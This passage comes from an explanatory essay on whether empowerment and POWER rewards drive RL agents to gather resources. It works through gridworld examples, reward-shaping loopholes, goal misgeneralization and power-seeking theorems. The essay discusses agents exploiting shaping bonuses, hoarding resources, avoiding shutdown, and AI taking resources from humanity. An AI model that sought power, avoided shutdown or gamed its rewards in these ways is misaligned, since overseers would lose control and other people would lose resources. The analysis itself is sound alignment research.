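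A curve of this kind can't get steeper as the budget grows. Suppose an agent uses the best mix of actions for a small budget half the time and the best mix for a large budget the other half. Its average spending is halfway between the two budgets, and the combined mix carries at least the average of the two amounts of information. The curve at the halfway point is therefore at least as high as the average of its two ends, so each extra unit of budget adds no more than the one before. This argument works when the budget limits average spending, as with a robot's long-run electricity bill. It doesn't work for an agent with only five coins, which can't spend more than that now and make up for it by spending less later.

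Takahashi and Hayashi also propose measuring bits per joule to report efficiency. A ratio like this would make a very different reward. The donation box gives one bit per coin with one coin, 0.67 with three and 0.43 with seven, so an agent rewarded for bits per coin would prefer to hold a single coin.

Diminishing returns also appear when the agent can vary the strength of its actions continuously. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximates empowerment by treating actions as small pushes with limited total power, which the agent observes through a noisy sensor. For a single motor, the standard formula for such a channel is

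E = ½ log₂(1 + P / N)

where P is the power and N is the noise. Power of three times the noise gives one bit, fifteen times gives two and sixty-three times gives three, so each further bit takes about four times as much power. With several motors, the best allocation starts with the one whose effects stand out most clearly from the noise and extends to the others as the budget grows.

### Stocks that run down

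These figures all measure empowerment at a single moment, but an agent usually tries to maximize its total reward over time. That total determines whether the robot vacuum has any reason to charge beyond twenty per cent.

Suppose a robot's battery drains by one percentage point a minute, even when the robot stands still, and its empowerment reward looks twenty minutes ahead. Someone is about to take away its charging dock. Once the dock is gone, the robot earns the full reward each minute until its charge falls below 20 per cent, when the reward starts to decline. A robot that starts with 41 per cent earns the full reward for one minute longer than a robot that starts with 40, and then goes through the same decline. Without discounting, each extra point above 20 is therefore worth the same amount, as it would be if the robot earned a fixed reward for each point it gained.

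With discounting, the extra minute counts for less because it comes later. A point of charge added at 40 per cent is worth only 12 per cent as much as one added at 20 per cent if the discount factor is 0.9 per minute, and 82 per cent as much if it is 0.99. A patient robot would charge fully before the dock disappeared. That counts as hoarding because the robot would hold more charge than it could use within the horizon, even though its empowerment at any one moment stops rising at 20 per cent.

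If the dock stays where it is, the robot has much less reason to store charge because it can come back later. How much an agent stores under an option-keeping reward therefore depends on whether it can get the resource again. A reward for each unit gained is the same in either case.

Tsiokos's feasible empowerment leaves this out because it checks total cost only against the starting budget. An agent that starts with one coin and earns another at each step could buy three items in three steps, but the check would allow it only one. Tsiokos acknowledges that feasible empowerment can be too low or too high when budgets are replenished or depend on what happens along the way.

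### Risk

Diminishing returns make an empowerment-maximizing agent cautious. An agent at the donation box with three coins has 2 bits of empowerment. Suppose we offer it an even bet of two coins. If it wins, it has five coins and 2.58 bits, and if it loses, it has one coin and 1 bit. Its expected empowerment after the bet is about 1.79 bits, so it should refuse. An agent rewarded for the number of coins it holds would be indifferent, because it expects to have three coins on average either way.

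Taking the bet is worth as much to the agent as having 2.46 coins for certain, so the agent would pay up to about half a coin to avoid it. It would accept the bet only if its chance of winning were above 63 per cent. If it held a thousand coins, the same bet would lower its expected reward by about three millionths of a bit, and it would be almost as indifferent to the bet as an agent with a resource reward.

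If the agent loses everything, it has no empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. Betting all three coins would lower its expected empowerment to 1.40 bits. The true loss could be larger, because an agent with nothing may have no way to earn more and could then receive no reward at any later step.

Thresholds reverse the effect. If the taxi costs ten coins and the agent has five, it has zero bits. An even bet of all five gives it a 50 per cent chance of one bit, and losing would still leave it at zero. In the three-step shop, an agent with four coins is indifferent to an even bet of one coin, because it keeps at least three, win or lose. An agent with three coins would refuse the same bet, since it could lose 0.74 bits and gain nothing. We therefore can't tell whether an option-keeping agent will be cautious without knowing what the resource buys.

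### Rewarding pickups without changing the goal

Designers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for useful intermediate steps, because a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from. For example, if the agent gets a point for each coin it picks up and no penalty for dropping one, it can earn a hundred points by dropping and picking up the same coin a hundred times. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general problem that an agent can profit from repeatedly returning to a place that gives a bonus on arrival and no penalty for leaving.

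Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is the number of keys the agent holds and γ is 0.9. Picking up a first key earns 0.9 points. Holding it costs 0.1 points per step, and using it costs a full point. If the agent picks up the key, holds it for two steps and then uses it, the discounted bonuses are

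0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 − 0.729 = 0

If it holds the key forever, the small charges also add up to exactly 0.9 in discounted terms, so it gains nothing by hoarding.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it moves on. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

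If the agent runs forever and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. It lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes the method's purpose as this: good policies for the modified reward should also be good for the original one.

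Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus that lacks the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. The only exception is a bonus that amounts to multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. The researchers traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lacked the potential form.

A resource bonus in this form may help an agent learn sooner that keys are useful, but it gives no lasting reason to collect them, so it is no longer a resource reward in the sense used here. If the agent had no other reward, every policy would earn the same total. The same is true if the potential is empowerment instead of the number of keys. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts intrinsic rewards into potential form so that they can guide learning without changing which policy is best. Training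 an agent to keep its options open for their own sake requires using empowerment itself as the reward.

### What happens at the end

Much reinforcement learning uses episodes that end after a fixed time or when the agent reaches a certain state. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then matters, because the agent's actions can affect where the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition normally subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last state, so its potential is never subtracted. An agent that ends an episode with five keys would keep the bonus for all five.

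Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent that starts next to both, in a state with zero potential, receives 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. Whenever γ is above about 0.1, the agent receives more for entering the first state, even though its original reward is 0.

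The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode. The last transition then subtracts the potential the agent still holds. If a time limit ends the episode, the state the agent is in at that moment gets zero potential, though it keeps its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. Giving no bonus on the last transition, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would keep the potential of the second-to-last state.

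For tasks that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also requires the potential to be bounded. Wealth can violate this condition. Suppose an agent can invest its money and earn 20 per cent per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the potential equals its wealth, the leftover term grows by 8 per cent per step instead of shrinking, and the agent has a reason to invest forever. If the potential were the logarithm of wealth, the leftover term would shrink to zero, because the logarithm grows by only a fixed amount each step.

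### Rewarding means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows with a three-state example that even a small resource reward can produce the worst possible result if it doesn't have the potential form.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching an instrumental state, where it loses one point per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal, it always returns to the common state.

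Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes a hundred steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 points per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives one point (M/20) for the instrumental state instead of subtracting one. Under the mistaken reward, an agent that stays there earns one point per step, while an agent that keeps going to the goal earns only about 0.21, so the best policy is to stay in the instrumental state forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step, and no policy can do worse. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental state would have the same effect.

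Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example, using reward functions that mix each state's true reward with its value, the later reward it leads to. However small the share of value, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often visit high-reward states but can often visit useful states that earn little themselves. A charging dock could be one of these useful states. If a floor takes a day to get dirty again, a vacuum cleaner that gets even a small reward for sitting on its dock may have little reason to leave it.

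The mistake can also arise without a designer adding a bonus. Some systems learn a reward function by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer, on the assumption that people judge only what happens in the clip. But a person may prefer a clip in which the agent picks up a key because the key will be useful later. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people judge single transitions by their later usefulness as well, the learned reward matches the value of each state, given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward gets stuck again. Marklund and colleagues also point to an agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

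Potential-based shaping would prevent the failure in the three-state example. If the instrumental state has a potential of 1 and there is no discounting, the agent gets a shaping bonus of 1 for entering that state, 0 for staying and −1 for leaving. These bonuses cancel over each cycle, and the agent still loses a point for each step it stays.

An option-keeping reward doesn't prevent the agent from staying in the instrumental state. There, the agent can reliably choose between two next states, so its empowerment over one step is 1 bit. In the common state it has about 0.005 bits, because its attempts to leave nearly always fail, and at the goal it has zero, because it can only go back. If we add 1.25 points per bit to the true reward, staying in the instrumental state earns 0.25 points per step, while the full cycle earns about 0.20. The agent therefore stays and again gets the worst possible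 true result. Diminishing returns on a larger stock don't help, because the problem comes from receiving the reward again at every step.

### Keys and chests

An agent can also learn to pursue a resource when the reward contains no mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in the Keys and Chests mazes earned reward only for opening chests, but it kept collecting spare keys. These detours delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

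The paper suggests that the agent learned to collect keys because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did, and because collecting keys and opening chests went together in training. More varied training, with spare keys in some mazes, might have helped. In another game from the same paper, the agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this problem.

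To calculate what an option-keeping reward would give for the same keys, suppose the agent observes only which chests are open, has time to reach all of them, and can't pick up any more keys. In a maze with ten chests, one key lets the agent open any one chest or none, which gives 11 possible outcomes, or 3.46 bits. Two keys give 5.81 bits and three give 7.46. In a maze with three chests, one, two and three keys give 2, 2.81 and 3 bits, and a fourth adds nothing. A resource reward would give the agent another point for the fourth key and for every key after that.

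When keys are scarce, the reward for chests, the resource reward and the option-keeping reward all favour picking up every key. An agent trained on empowerment in only such mazes could therefore also learn to collect as many keys as possible, and keep doing so in mazes where extra keys don't add to its options.

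## In which small gridworlds do the two rewards choose differently?

In mazes where keys are scarce, an agent collects every key under either reward, so we can't tell from its behaviour which reward it has. In other gridworlds the agent chooses differently under each reward, and some of these are small enough to count every outcome by hand. Suppose every action works as intended, so empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose also that the resource reward is one point for each coin the agent holds.

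### An empty room

In a room of 5 × 5 cells, an agent can move north, south, east or west, or wait, and it observes only its position. With a horizon of two steps, it can reach 13 cells from the centre (the centre itself, the four cells next to it and eight that are two steps away), so its empowerment there is 3.70 bits. It can reach nine cells from the middle of a wall (3.17 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits). An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore walks to the centre and stays there. Ji and colleagues trained an agent in a room of this size and it did the same, although they used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of a fixed horizon.

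The room contains no coins, so the resource reward is zero everywhere and gives an agent no reason to move. If we put a coin in one corner, the resource-maximizing agent goes to pick it up. The empowerment-maximizing agent stays in the centre if the coin buys nothing.

The advantage of the centre depends on the horizon. In four steps, the agent can get from the centre to all 25 cells, but from a corner to only 15. In eight steps it can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is 4.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this indifference in an agent that can do everything the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

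Harris, working with Simon Suo, mapped POWER in mazes without resources. With a discount factor of 0.01, where almost nothing beyond the next step counts, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends, and all the junctions were about equal. With a discount factor of 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris says POWER concentrates in fewer states as the agent looks further ahead, and suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for those states.

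But the maps compare cells for one discount factor at a time, and the differences between cells can be tiny. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that if the agent can move between two states in one step in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, neighbouring cells can differ by no more than 0.01. The central cells rank first, but a far-sighted agent gains little by moving one cell closer to them.

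### Worthless coins

Now suppose the middle of one wall has a door to a vault that holds 100 coins. The door locks behind anyone who enters, and there is nothing to buy inside. The agent goes in under the resource reward, because it will have 100 points instead of none, but stays out under the empowerment reward, because only one outcome is possible inside the vault and its empowerment there would be 0 bits.

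The vault still adds to the agent's empowerment while the agent is outside, because empowerment counts a place the agent could enter even if it could never leave again. From the cell in front of the door, the agent can reach ten places in two steps, compared with nine without the vault, so its empowerment is 3.32 bits instead of 3.17.

Light switches show the opposite case, in which an agent has many options and no wealth. Suppose the agent can spend three steps in one of two cubicles. The first has three light switches, and at each step the agent can flip one or wait. It can produce any of eight patterns of light, so its empowerment is 3 bits, but it gets no coins. The second has a machine that gives out one worthless coin per button press. The agent can end up with zero to three coins, which is four outcomes, or 2 bits, if it observes how many it has. An agent with the resource reward chooses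 the machine and leaves with three coins, while an empowerment-maximizing agent chooses the switches.

With a longer horizon, empowerment favours the machine too. The switches never offer more than eight patterns, but in eight steps the agent could collect any number of coins from zero to eight, which makes nine outcomes. But it gets no reward for pressing the button, because its empowerment comes from being able to choose how many coins to collect, and it has that choice whether or not it collects any. If it already has 100 coins, it can still reach nine totals in eight steps, from 100 to 108.

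Belikov warns that an empowerment-driven agent might get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. This could happen if the agent is rewarded for effective empowerment. Under a reward for potential empowerment, it could stand beside the three switches and never touch them, because its potential empowerment is 3 bits however they are set.

An agent can also lose options by selling something useful. Suppose a bridge joins two islands of eight cells each, and the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach any cell. If the agent observes only its position, it has 16 possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 4 bits. Someone offers it 50 coins for the bridge, but the coins buy nothing. The agent sells under the resource reward but refuses under empowerment, because the sale would confine it to eight cells and reduce its empowerment to 3 bits.

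Losing access to half the map lowers empowerment by one bit, whether the map has 16 cells or 16 million. If a designer added the two rewards together, with ten points per bit and one point per coin, the agent would therefore give up access to half of any map for eleven coins.

### The untaken coin

In the vault and on the islands, collecting coins is a bad choice because it takes away the agent's freedom to move and the coins are worthless. A more surprising case involves a useful coin that takes only one step to pick up.

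The coin lies on the floor within the agent's reach and stays there until the agent takes it. The agent can't put the coin down again, but it can spend it on a lamp, a rug or a chair. Taking the coin and buying an item each take one step. The agent keeps whatever it buys, and it observes whether it has nothing, the coin or one of the items.

With a horizon of one step, an agent has more empowerment if it holds the coin. It can then keep the coin or buy any of the three items, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. If it has left the coin on the floor, it can only take it or leave it there, which makes two outcomes, or 1 bit.

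With a horizon of two steps, the agent has higher empowerment before it takes the coin than after. It can take the coin and buy any of the three items, take the coin and keep it, or leave it where it is, which makes five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. An agent that holds the coin has only four, because it can't return to having nothing. Longer horizons don't add outcomes in either case. An agent that maximizes two-step empowerment stands beside the coin forever, because no other state would give it as much reward. An agent that maximizes the resource reward takes the coin at once and never spends it.

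This happens because anything the agent could bring about within two steps of taking the coin, it can already bring about within three steps from where it is now. Taking the coin can increase its empowerment only by saving it a step, which helps only if the horizon is too short to include both picking up the coin and spending it. Taking the coin also permanently removes the outcome of having nothing. A reader of Harris's posts made a similar argument about people, and Harris agreed with it. If a life has a fixed length and every decision rules something out, counting options would give babies more power than adults.

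The agent loses less by taking a coin that can buy more. If the shop sold a hundred items, taking the coin would reduce the number of outcomes from 102 to 101, a loss of 0.014 bits.

POWER reverses in the same way. Suppose each of the five outcomes has an independent random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent that holds the coin can settle on the best of four outcomes, so its POWER is 4/5 whatever the discount factor. An agent that has left the coin can get an item only after spending a step holding the coin. If w is the average reward per step of its best plan that starts with taking the coin, and u is the reward for leaving it, the agent gets whichever is larger. Averaged over u, this is (1 + w²)/2, and w² averages (2 + γ + γ²)/6, so

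POWER(coin on the floor) = 2/3 + (γ + γ²)/12

When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters and the agent chooses between two outcomes, so its POWER is close to 2/3. When γ is close to 1, the step spent holding the coin hardly matters and the agent chooses among five outcomes, so its POWER is close to 5/6. Leaving the coin gives more POWER than taking it if γ is above about 0.86.

According to a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad restates, a state with more options tends to have more POWER. Here, a sufficiently patient agent has more options in the state where the coin is still on the floor.

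An agent with a particular task would usually take the coin. If γ is close to 1 and each of the five outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, there is a four-in-five chance that the agent must take the coin to reach the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example of a similar mismatch, in which one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of the reward functions. An agent rewarded for POWER itself may have no reason to collect resources, even when collecting them would help with most tasks it might be given.

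### Being rich and getting rich

In the world with the coin, an agent with a two-step horizon can be in one of three situations:

| Situation | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| There is no coin anywhere | 1 | 0 |
| The agent holds the coin | 4 | 2 |
| The coin is on the floor within reach | 5 | 2.32 |

When Salge and colleagues ask whether one would rather be rich than poor, they compare the first two situations, where the richer agent has 2 bits more empowerment. But an agent deciding whether to take the coin already has it within reach, and taking it would lower its empowerment by 0.32 bits. An agent can therefore benefit from starting with more and still have no incentive to acquire what is already within its reach. Free disposal doesn't change this, because an agent that has taken the coin can leave it unspent but can't act as if it were still on the floor.

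The result depends on the coin staying where it is, just as storing charge was less useful to the robot vacuum when nobody was going to remove its dock.

### When the agent should take the coin

Suppose a rival takes the coin with probability q at the end of each step in which it is still on the floor. The agent's current empowerment is still 2.32 bits, because it can take the coin before the rival does. If the agent waits, its empowerment at the next step will be 2.32 bits with probability 1 − q and 0 bits otherwise, whereas if it takes the coin, it will certainly have 2 bits.

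An agent that considers only its next state takes the coin if q is above 14 per cent. One that adds up its empowerment over time takes it at a much lower q, because losing the coin would reduce its reward at every later step. The threshold is 1.6 per cent per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.16 per cent with 0.99. A patient agent with an option-keeping reward could therefore take almost everything useful that anyone else might take. Fixing q is a simplification, since a real rival might respond to what the agent does.

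Letting the agent put the coin back on the floor also removes its reason to leave the coin there, because it can still end up with nothing after picking the coin up. With a one-step horizon, the agent can then reach five outcomes if it is holding the coin and two if it isn't. With two steps or more, it can reach five from either state, so it has no reason to prefer one. POWER slightly favours holding the coin at any discount factor below 1, because the agent can get each outcome sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, POWER is 0.83 for holding the coin and 0.81 for leaving it.

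The agent in Ji and colleagues' key world can undo its choice in the same way, by returning the key to the square where it found it. Picking up the key therefore doesn't permanently rule anything out, and carrying it to the middle of the room saves a trip back to fetch it.

Holding an object can limit what an agent does, even if the agent can let go. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment while a simulated robot arm moves a block. The estimate rises as the gripper approaches and grasps the block. It falls while the arm carries the block through the air, because the gripper must stay closed to keep control of the block. When the arm lowers the block and releases it, the estimate rises again, because the arm can pick it up or move away.

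### What the agent observes

The advantage of leaving the coin comes entirely from one extra outcome, having no coin. That outcome counts only if the agent can distinguish it from having an unspent coin.

Suppose the agent observes which item it owns but can't observe the coin. An unspent coin then looks the same as no coin. With a two-step horizon, the agent can reach the same four outcomes whether it holds the coin or leaves it: nothing, a lamp, a rug or a chair. It therefore no longer has a reason to leave the coin. With a one-step horizon, holding the coin gives 2 bits and leaving it gives 0. If the shop closes, the coin adds nothing at any horizon, because the agent can neither spend it nor observe it.

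A coin that buys nothing can still affect empowerment if the agent observes it. Without the shop, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment while it can still choose whether to take the coin, and 0 bits afterwards. An agent maximizing empowerment would therefore leave the coin on the floor to keep that choice.

Salge and colleagues describe an experiment with a box that shows the same dependence on what the agent can observe. An agent with a five-step horizon moves around a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but not observe it, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it can also observe the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because it can distinguish futures in which the box ends up in different places. If the box is fixed, it blocks the agent's way, so empowerment is lower near it whether or not the agent can observe it.

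Observing more can also change when the agent should take the coin. If the agent remembers everything it has done, buying a lamp immediately and buying it one step later count as different outcomes. With a two-step horizon, an agent that holds the coin has seven possible histories and one that has left it has six. With a three-step horizon, the counts are ten with the coin and thirteen without it. The agent still leaves the coin, but only if it looks one step further ahead than before.

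| Choice | Horizon (steps) | Coins held | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in the centre or in a corner | 2 | 0 or 0 | 3.70 or 2.58 |
| Stay outside the vault door or go in | 2 | 0 or 100 | 3.32 or 0 |
| Use the light switches or the coin machine | 3 | 0 or 3 | 3 or 2 |
| Keep the bridge or sell it | long enough to reach every cell | 0 or 50 | 4 or 3 |
| Leave the coin or take it | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
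| Leave the coin or take it | 2 | 0 or 1 | 2.32 or 2 |
| The same, if the agent can drop the coin | 2 | 0 or 1 | 2.32 or 2.32 |
| The same, if the agent can't observe the coin | 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 2 |

### Agents that moved blocks

An older experiment, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), used blocks of earth as the resource in a three-dimensional gridworld inspired by *Minecraft*. An agent could pick up, place or destroy blocks, but it could carry only one at a time. To choose an action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each state it could enter next. It then chose the state from which those sequences ended in the largest number of different places. Only the agent's final position counted, so a block added value only if it helped the agent reach more places.

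Three agents with the same reward but different bodies treated the blocks differently. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent dug down and destroyed the blocks, because they were only in its way. An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. If the reward had been one point for each block held, all three would have had a reason to pick up a block and keep it.

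Empowerment for the agent that couldn't climb still included the places it could have dug down to, just as empowerment for an agent outside the vault includes the vault. Salge and colleagues mention another proposed measure, sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return, so it would exclude both the hole and the vault.

In another of these worlds, a stream of lava separated a climbing agent from the larger part of the map. The agent usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the lava and walked across. Unlike the agent that lost options by spending a coin in the shop with apples and pears, this one gained options by using up its block, because the bridge opened up so much new ground. It only ever chose the best next state, with no explicit plan to build a bridge, but each step towards the bridge raised its estimated empowerment.

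The agents in these experiments had room for only one block, so the results can't show whether they would have hoarded blocks. They also had a perfect model of their world and no rivals. More recently, Ji and colleagues trained an empowerment-maximizing agent that built a house in Crafter, a survival game with several kinds of resources.

An agent has a recurring reason to collect a resource that runs down. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gridworld agents with a five-step horizon preferred places such as the middle of a room but went to a food source when their energy was low, so they kept alternating between the two. If they had been rewarded for the amount of energy they held, they would have had no reason to return to the middle of the room.

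## Do theorems about power-seeking show that agents will gather resources?

A few gridworlds can show that an agent with an option-keeping reward sometimes leaves a useful coin behind, but not how common such cases are. Theorems can cover many environments at once, and researchers have proved several about power-seeking agents. However, only one of the models used in these theorems includes resources. The theorems also concern agents that seek options as a means to some other goal, and such an agent may take a coin that an agent rewarded for options would leave.

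### A model that includes resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to state Omohundro's argument mathematically. They divide the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there. An action may use up resources, leave them intact or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a plan that gives the highest total score.

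If every state in a region gets the same score, the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so anything it does there can only be a means to something elsewhere. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that produces new resources at some point and uses none up, though it may need some on hand. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources on hand.

Suppose a region the agent is indifferent to offers a "cheap lunch", and one of the agent's best plans leaves idle the resources needed to take it. Then at least one best plan includes the lunch. This result is weak, because another plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good. The main theorem adds the condition that the resources from the region let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Every best plan then takes something from the region.

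The theorem also covers regions the agent cares about a little. If the agent can gain eight points elsewhere, and the region's best and worst states differ by only five points, it still takes the resources.

This guarantees only that the agent takes at least one action that produces resources, not that it takes everything in the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show how much an agent might take. Each region consists of cells that hold a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to end up with as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

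Suppose a region the agent doesn't care about has four cells to burn, and the other regions contain ten 0s. The agent burns all four cells and uses the energy to change four 0s into 1s. It then burns three of the remaining six 0s to change the other three, for a total of seven new 1s. If the other regions contained only two 0s, the agent would need to burn only two cells. It would have no reason to burn the rest, because leftover energy adds nothing to its score. So this agent accumulates resources but doesn't have a reason to hoard them.

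The result depends on generous assumptions. It again assumes free disposal, meaning that extra resources can never hurt, and it assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent can act in every region at once and that only the final state counts, so gathering resources in one region never delays its work in another.

That last assumption matters when Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to people. Some writers expect powerful AI systems to leave humanity alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere in the universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this isn't enough, because one would have to show that taking Earth's resources uses up more resources than it yields, and sunlight alone delivers about ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. Their reply is correct for an agent that can be everywhere at once, but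 an agent that has to choose where to go next might well skip a poor region for a richer one.

### The Bit Universe with a reward for options

An agent rewarded for keeping its options open doesn't fit this model, because its reward depends on what it could still do and not only on the final state. In the Bit Universe, it may do the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

Suppose the agent has no energy and observes two cells in different regions, both holding a 0. Within two steps, it can leave them alone, burn either one, burn both, or burn one and use the energy to change the other into a 1. That makes six outcomes, or 2.58 bits of empowerment. Once it has burned the first cell, it can only leave the second one alone, change it or burn it. That makes three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, so the agent has more empowerment if it burns nothing. An agent that wants a 1 in the second cell and doesn't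 care about the first burns the first cell straight away.

If the agent rewarded for options can't observe the first cell, it no longer has a reason to preserve that cell. With a two-step horizon, it can reach the same three states of the second cell whether or not it has burned the first. With a one-step horizon, burning the first cell raises the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, because the agent then has energy ready to use. For an agent rewarded for options, not observing a region has much the same effect as indifference does in the theorem.

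### Why most rewards favour more options

Turner and colleagues compare sets of options and leave resources out of their model. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a landing from which the robot can enter room B or room C. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there permanently, and it is so patient that only the reward in that room matters.

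If we relabel room A as room B, the robot's one option on the left becomes one of its two options on the right. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left. Their general definition describes an option by how often the agent would visit each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. The relabelling must swap states in pairs.

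Now suppose the three rooms have rewards of 5, 3 and 1, in some order. Of the six possible arrangements, the left door is better in the two where room A has the 5, and the right door is better in the other four. Swapping the rewards of rooms A and B turns any arrangement that favours the left door into one that favours the right, because it moves the 5 behind the right door. Each arrangement that favours the left door is therefore paired with a different one that favours the right, so the left door can't be better in more than half of them. The right door is better in more than half because arrangements with the 5 in room C favour it both before and after the swap.

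The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that within every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it. They prove that a state has more POWER than another for most reward functions if it has more options, meaning that its options include a copy of the other state's options. They also prove that when two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, the one leading to more options is optimal for most reward functions. These results hold for any discount factor, but they require exact symmetries that few environments have.

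A further theorem needs less symmetry. It covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, so only the states or cycles where they end up matter. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If there are 99 other states where the agent could stay, and all the rewards are different, shutdown is the best place to end up in only one out of a hundred ways of assigning those rewards to the states. In *Pac-Man*, letting a ghost catch the player leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

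The same theorem implies that a robot with such a goal also tends not to stay forever in any other single state, such as sitting at a particular spot on the floor. The robot can still cross that spot on its way somewhere else, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown completely.

### The resource conjecture

Turner and colleagues discuss resource accumulation only in the paper's closing discussion, where they conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER will disempower others.

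To prove the conjecture for a given environment, one must show that an agent can reach more lasting outcomes by gathering resources than by not gathering them. This is true of the coin on the floor, because the agent has to take it to reach four of its five lasting outcomes. But the locked vault is a single lasting outcome however many coins it holds, so the theorem disfavours it, as it does shutdown. The theorem favours resources only to the extent that they lead to outcomes the agent couldn't otherwise reach.

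It also covers only where agents end up, not what they do on the way, which is when they would gather resources. Turner and colleagues warn that seeking POWER can be a detour for most reward functions. Their example is equivalent to a robot that can go to a balcony or straight to a corridor with two rooms. From the balcony, it can stay or continue to the corridor. The balcony has more POWER because it gives access to three places to stay, while the corridor gives access to two. But unless the balcony has the highest reward of the three, going there first delays the robot by a step, so the balcony is the best choice for only a third of reward functions.

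All of these results describe optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies with symmetric distributions of rewards, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and small experiments in gridworlds. It also cites Turner's later argument that trained policies do not optimize reward. For example, the agent rewarded for opening chests during training kept collecting spare keys afterwards, and nobody could have predicted this by working out the optimal policy for its reward.

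### Random desires

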